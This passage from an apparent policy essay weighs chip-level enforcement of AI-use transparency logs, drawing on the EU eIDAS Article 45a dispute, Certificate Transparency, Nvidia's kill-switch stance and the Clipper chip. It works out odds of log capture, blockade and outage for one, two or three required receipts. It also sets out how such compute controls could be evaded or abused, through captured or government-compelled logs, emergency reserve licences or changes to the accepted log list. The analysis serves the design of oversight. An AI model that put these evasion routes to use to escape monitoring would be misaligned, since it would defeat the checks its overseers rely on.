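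Browser makers also objected that they might not be able to add new security checks. Google's *Qualified certificates with qualified risks* (2023) said this could hold back web security for decades. A campaign statement from Last Chance for eIDAS (2023) reported that European Signature Dialog, whose members sell QWACs, expected browsers to need permission from ETSI, a European standards body, before applying checks such as Certificate Transparency. If that reading had prevailed, a browser might have had to accept an unlogged certificate because it came from a government-approved provider.

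The Internet Governance Project's *Fragmenting the Web* (2023) described the change as moving the decision about whom to trust from browsers to governments. Supporters of the change could have agreed, since they thought elected governments had a better claim to make that decision.

The EU adopted the law in 2024. Article 45a, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 45a Cybersecurity precautionary measures* (2024), forbids browser makers from taking measures that conflict with their duty to recognise QWACs. They may take precautions only if they have "substantiated concerns" about a security breach or the integrity of particular certificates, and they must report these concerns to the Commission and the national supervisor. Critics expected the supervisor to make the final decision.

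Technical standards have since eased the conflict. *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (Dikshit, Hölzmer and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to use a QWAC. In the first, the QWAC secures the connection, so its issuer has to be on both the browser's list and a government's. In the second, an ordinary certificate secures the connection and a separate QWAC supplies the owner's name. The browser can still reject the ordinary certificate if it has no SCTs. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025) adopts a standard that allows both, from 6 January 2027, and repeats that browser makers remain free to secure the web as they think best. Mozilla turned on QWAC support in desktop Firefox 153.

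After studying the documents and interviewing 15 experts from both sides, Dikshit and colleagues concluded that many of the arguments depended on how the EU would implement the law. So far, its implementation has left browser makers most of their power to refuse. But the Commission can revise the standards, and Article 45a remains in force. A similar law for AI could stop a chipmaker from abusing its position, but it could also make the chipmaker accept receipts from a government-controlled log.

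### Nvidia and the kill switch

An AI enforcer would be harder to avoid than a browser. Roughly two-thirds of web users use Chrome, but any of them can install Firefox in a few minutes. By most estimates in 2025, Nvidia sold more than 80% of the AI chips used in data centres. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, made nearly all of the most advanced ones, including those Google and Amazon design for themselves. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had a little over 60% of the cloud infrastructure market. A company that lost access to Nvidia's chips would have to adapt its software to other chips and then compete for a limited supply of them.

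This dependence would affect honest companies most, so an enforcer may have great power over them long before it can stop the executive. If suppliers with 90% of the world's AI chips refused a customer, a new company that needed 50,000 chips to train a model probably couldn't find them elsewhere and might go out of business. A plotter who needed only eight could still find them easily.

In August 2025 David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, wrote that Nvidia's chips had no kill switches or backdoors and shouldn't have any. American lawmakers were considering tracking requirements for exported chips, and Chinese regulators had just summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained such features. Reber argued that hackers and hostile governments would look for any hidden control, and that one flaw could endanger hospitals, banks and everyone else who relied on the chips. He accepted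 tools for finding or wiping a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses to use them.

Reber also cited Clipper, an encryption chip that the American government promoted in 1993. Government agencies would have held a copy of each chip's key so that the police could listen to calls. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could attach false data to a call to keep it encrypted while preventing the police from recovering the key. Few people bought phones with the chip, and the government gave up. Clipper had exposed honest users to a new risk without reliably catching people who wanted to evade it.

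Nvidia had a commercial reason to say all this, since Chinese customers wouldn't want chips that the US government could switch off. Its chips already run only firmware with a valid signature, so their owners depend on Nvidia's keys to some extent. Supporters of chip controls can reasonably add that a published, tested mechanism is different from a secret backdoor, and that most proposals would not let anyone send a chip a command to stop.

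But a chip that needs a log receipt for each request would stop working when the receipts stopped, so whoever controlled enough of the logs would in effect have a kill switch. Reber's comparison with phones shows why this danger is hard to remove. If the chip's owner could switch off the receipt requirement, as a phone's owner can switch off tracking, the executive would switch it off too.

### Who reads the log?

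The enforcer could also use the log to spy on people. Certificate Transparency already reduces privacy slightly, because anyone can read the website names in its logs, including internal ones that a company would prefer to hide. Google rejected proposals to let owners conceal those names, since attackers could have concealed theirs as well. A log of AI use would raise the same problem with far more sensitive information, because people ask models about their illnesses, marriages and employers.

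A log that stores only hashes of requests doesn't fully protect users' privacy. A long, unusual request is safe, because nobody can work backwards from the hash. But someone who wanted to know who had asked "how do I report my boss for fraud?" could hash that question and search the log for the result. An ordinary computer can test a million likely questions in about a second. The software could prevent this by adding a secret random number to each request before hashing it, but someone other than the user would have to hold that number so that investigators could still check a plotter's requests.

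The time and sender of each log entry can be revealing even if the content stays secret. If a newspaper's account sends hundreds of requests the night after an official leaks a document, the government may guess which newspaper has it. An executive might learn from his company's log which employees had used a model to examine his conduct.

Surveillance systems have been used against the people in charge. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used the wiretapping functions in Vodafone Greece's network, which were there for lawful police requests, to listen to about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's. A log of what every minister, judge and general asked an AI model would be even more useful to someone planning a coup.

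The enforcer can check a receipt without anyone reading the entry, so it doesn't need the key that decrypts entries. Several people outside the company and the government could each hold a share of that key, as outside organisations could hold shares of the key to a model's weights. A public record of every time they opened an entry would show whether the authorities were searching much more often than they admitted.

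### Rules for the enforcer

The simplest restraint is to let the enforcer check only whether a valid receipt exists. A chip that compares a signature and a hash has no information about whether the user is a critic of the government or a rival of the chipmaker, so it can't refuse anyone on those grounds. The log should likewise sign every properly formed entry. It can still identify senders by their network addresses, though, and in 2018 Google's logs turned away some organisations far more often than others without looking at the certificates. A relay could hide the address, as in Apple's and Meta's private AI services.

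This shifts the enforcer's discretion to the list of logs whose receipts count. Someone who controlled the list could add a log run by friends who would sign anything, or remove an honest one. The list should be public, and changes should take effect only after a delay, perhaps 30 days, so that people can object. Chips could reject a new list that hadn't been in a transparency log for that long.

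Browser makers' experience suggests that published rules help outsiders check an enforcer. In July 2026 Google told the Spanish certificate authority Firmaprofesional that several of its certificates broke a specific section of Chrome's policy. Firmaprofesional (2026) found another itself, and Google set a cut-off date 82 days after its first message. The authority decided not to ask for an exemption. Because the rule and the facts were public, others could judge whether Google had applied the rule fairly.

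Google's own certificates have also broken the rules. In May 2018, a new internal tool gave some of them SCTs from two Google logs, instead of one from Google and one from another operator. A test version of Chrome displayed warnings, and Google later publicly reported the mistake. The error was minor, and Google could have changed Chrome to hide it. Still, an automatic check that applies to its author is reassuring, because Google would have to visibly change the software to exempt itself.

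The reserve licence that would let chips run for an hour when the logs fail needs a safeguard too. Many hospitals let a doctor who declares an emergency open a patient's record without the usual permission, then review the access afterwards. Similarly, two people might have to sign a declaration naming the machines and the reason before the chips could use the reserve. The chips would later send the declaration to the logs with the stored hashes. The executive could still get his memo, but he would need an accomplice and would leave a public record of having claimed an emergency. A head of state could explain such a claim more easily, because he can declare real emergencies.

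### Three logs

Using several logs would make it harder for any one operator to abuse its position. Suppose there are three, each with an independent 10% chance of capture, meaning that someone gains control of the log by bribing, hacking or threatening its operator. They might want false receipts, which would let them run a model without leaving an entry, or a blockade, which would deny receipts to their opponents.

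Suppose there are three logs, each with an independent 10% chance of being captured. If a chip needs only one receipt, whoever captures any one log can issue false receipts, and the chance that at least one log is captured is 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. Blocking everyone requires capturing all three logs, because any honest log could still supply the receipt, and the chance that all three are captured is 0.1³ = 0.1%. If a chip needs all three receipts, the chance of a blockade rises to 27.1%, because one captured log can block everyone, and the chance of false receipts falls to 0.1%.

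If the chip requires two receipts, both kinds of abuse require capturing at least two of the three logs. If each log independently has a 10% chance of being captured, the chance of exactly two captures is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7% and the chance of three is 0.1%, for a total of 2.8%.

The number of receipts required also affects how often honest users lose service. If three logs are each available 99% of the time and fail independently, at least two are working 99.97% of the time (3 × 0.99² × 0.01 + 0.99³), but all three are working only 97.03% of the time.

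| Receipts needed | Chance of false receipts | Chance of a blockade | Service available | Time without service per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 27.1% | 0.1% | 99.9999% | About half a minute |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% | 99.97% | About 2.6 hours |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% | 97.03% | Nearly 11 days |

Requiring two receipts looks like the best compromise unless one kind of abuse is much worse than the other. But every figure in the table assumes that the logs fail or are compromised independently. In 2018, the two Google logs that Let's Encrypt used failed together because both were behind the same overload protection. Even different companies may run their logs on servers rented from the same cloud host.

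Governments are the most serious common cause. If all three operators are in one country, its government may be able to order all of them to issue false receipts and forbid them to tell anyone. If the government is certain to succeed, the chance of either abuse is 100%, however many receipts a chip needs. Even a 5% chance that the government compels all three would raise the risk of each abuse from 2.8% to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028 = 7.7%, if a chip needs two receipts and the earlier figures otherwise apply.

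Adding more logs in the same country would hardly reduce the total risk. With nine logs, five of which must issue receipts, the independent risk falls to about 0.09%, but the government could compel all nine as easily as three, so the total would still be about 5.1%.

Placing each log in a different country is better. Suppose a head of state controls the log in his own country and has a 10% chance of capturing each foreign one. With three logs and two receipts needed, he has to capture only one of the two foreign logs, and his chance is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. With five logs and three receipts needed, he has to capture two of the four foreign logs, and his chance falls to about 5.2%. But foreign governments would gain some power over his country's computers, since any three of them together could stop the receipts. He might also order the chipmaker to change the list of accepted logs, and then he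 wouldn't need to capture any foreign ones.
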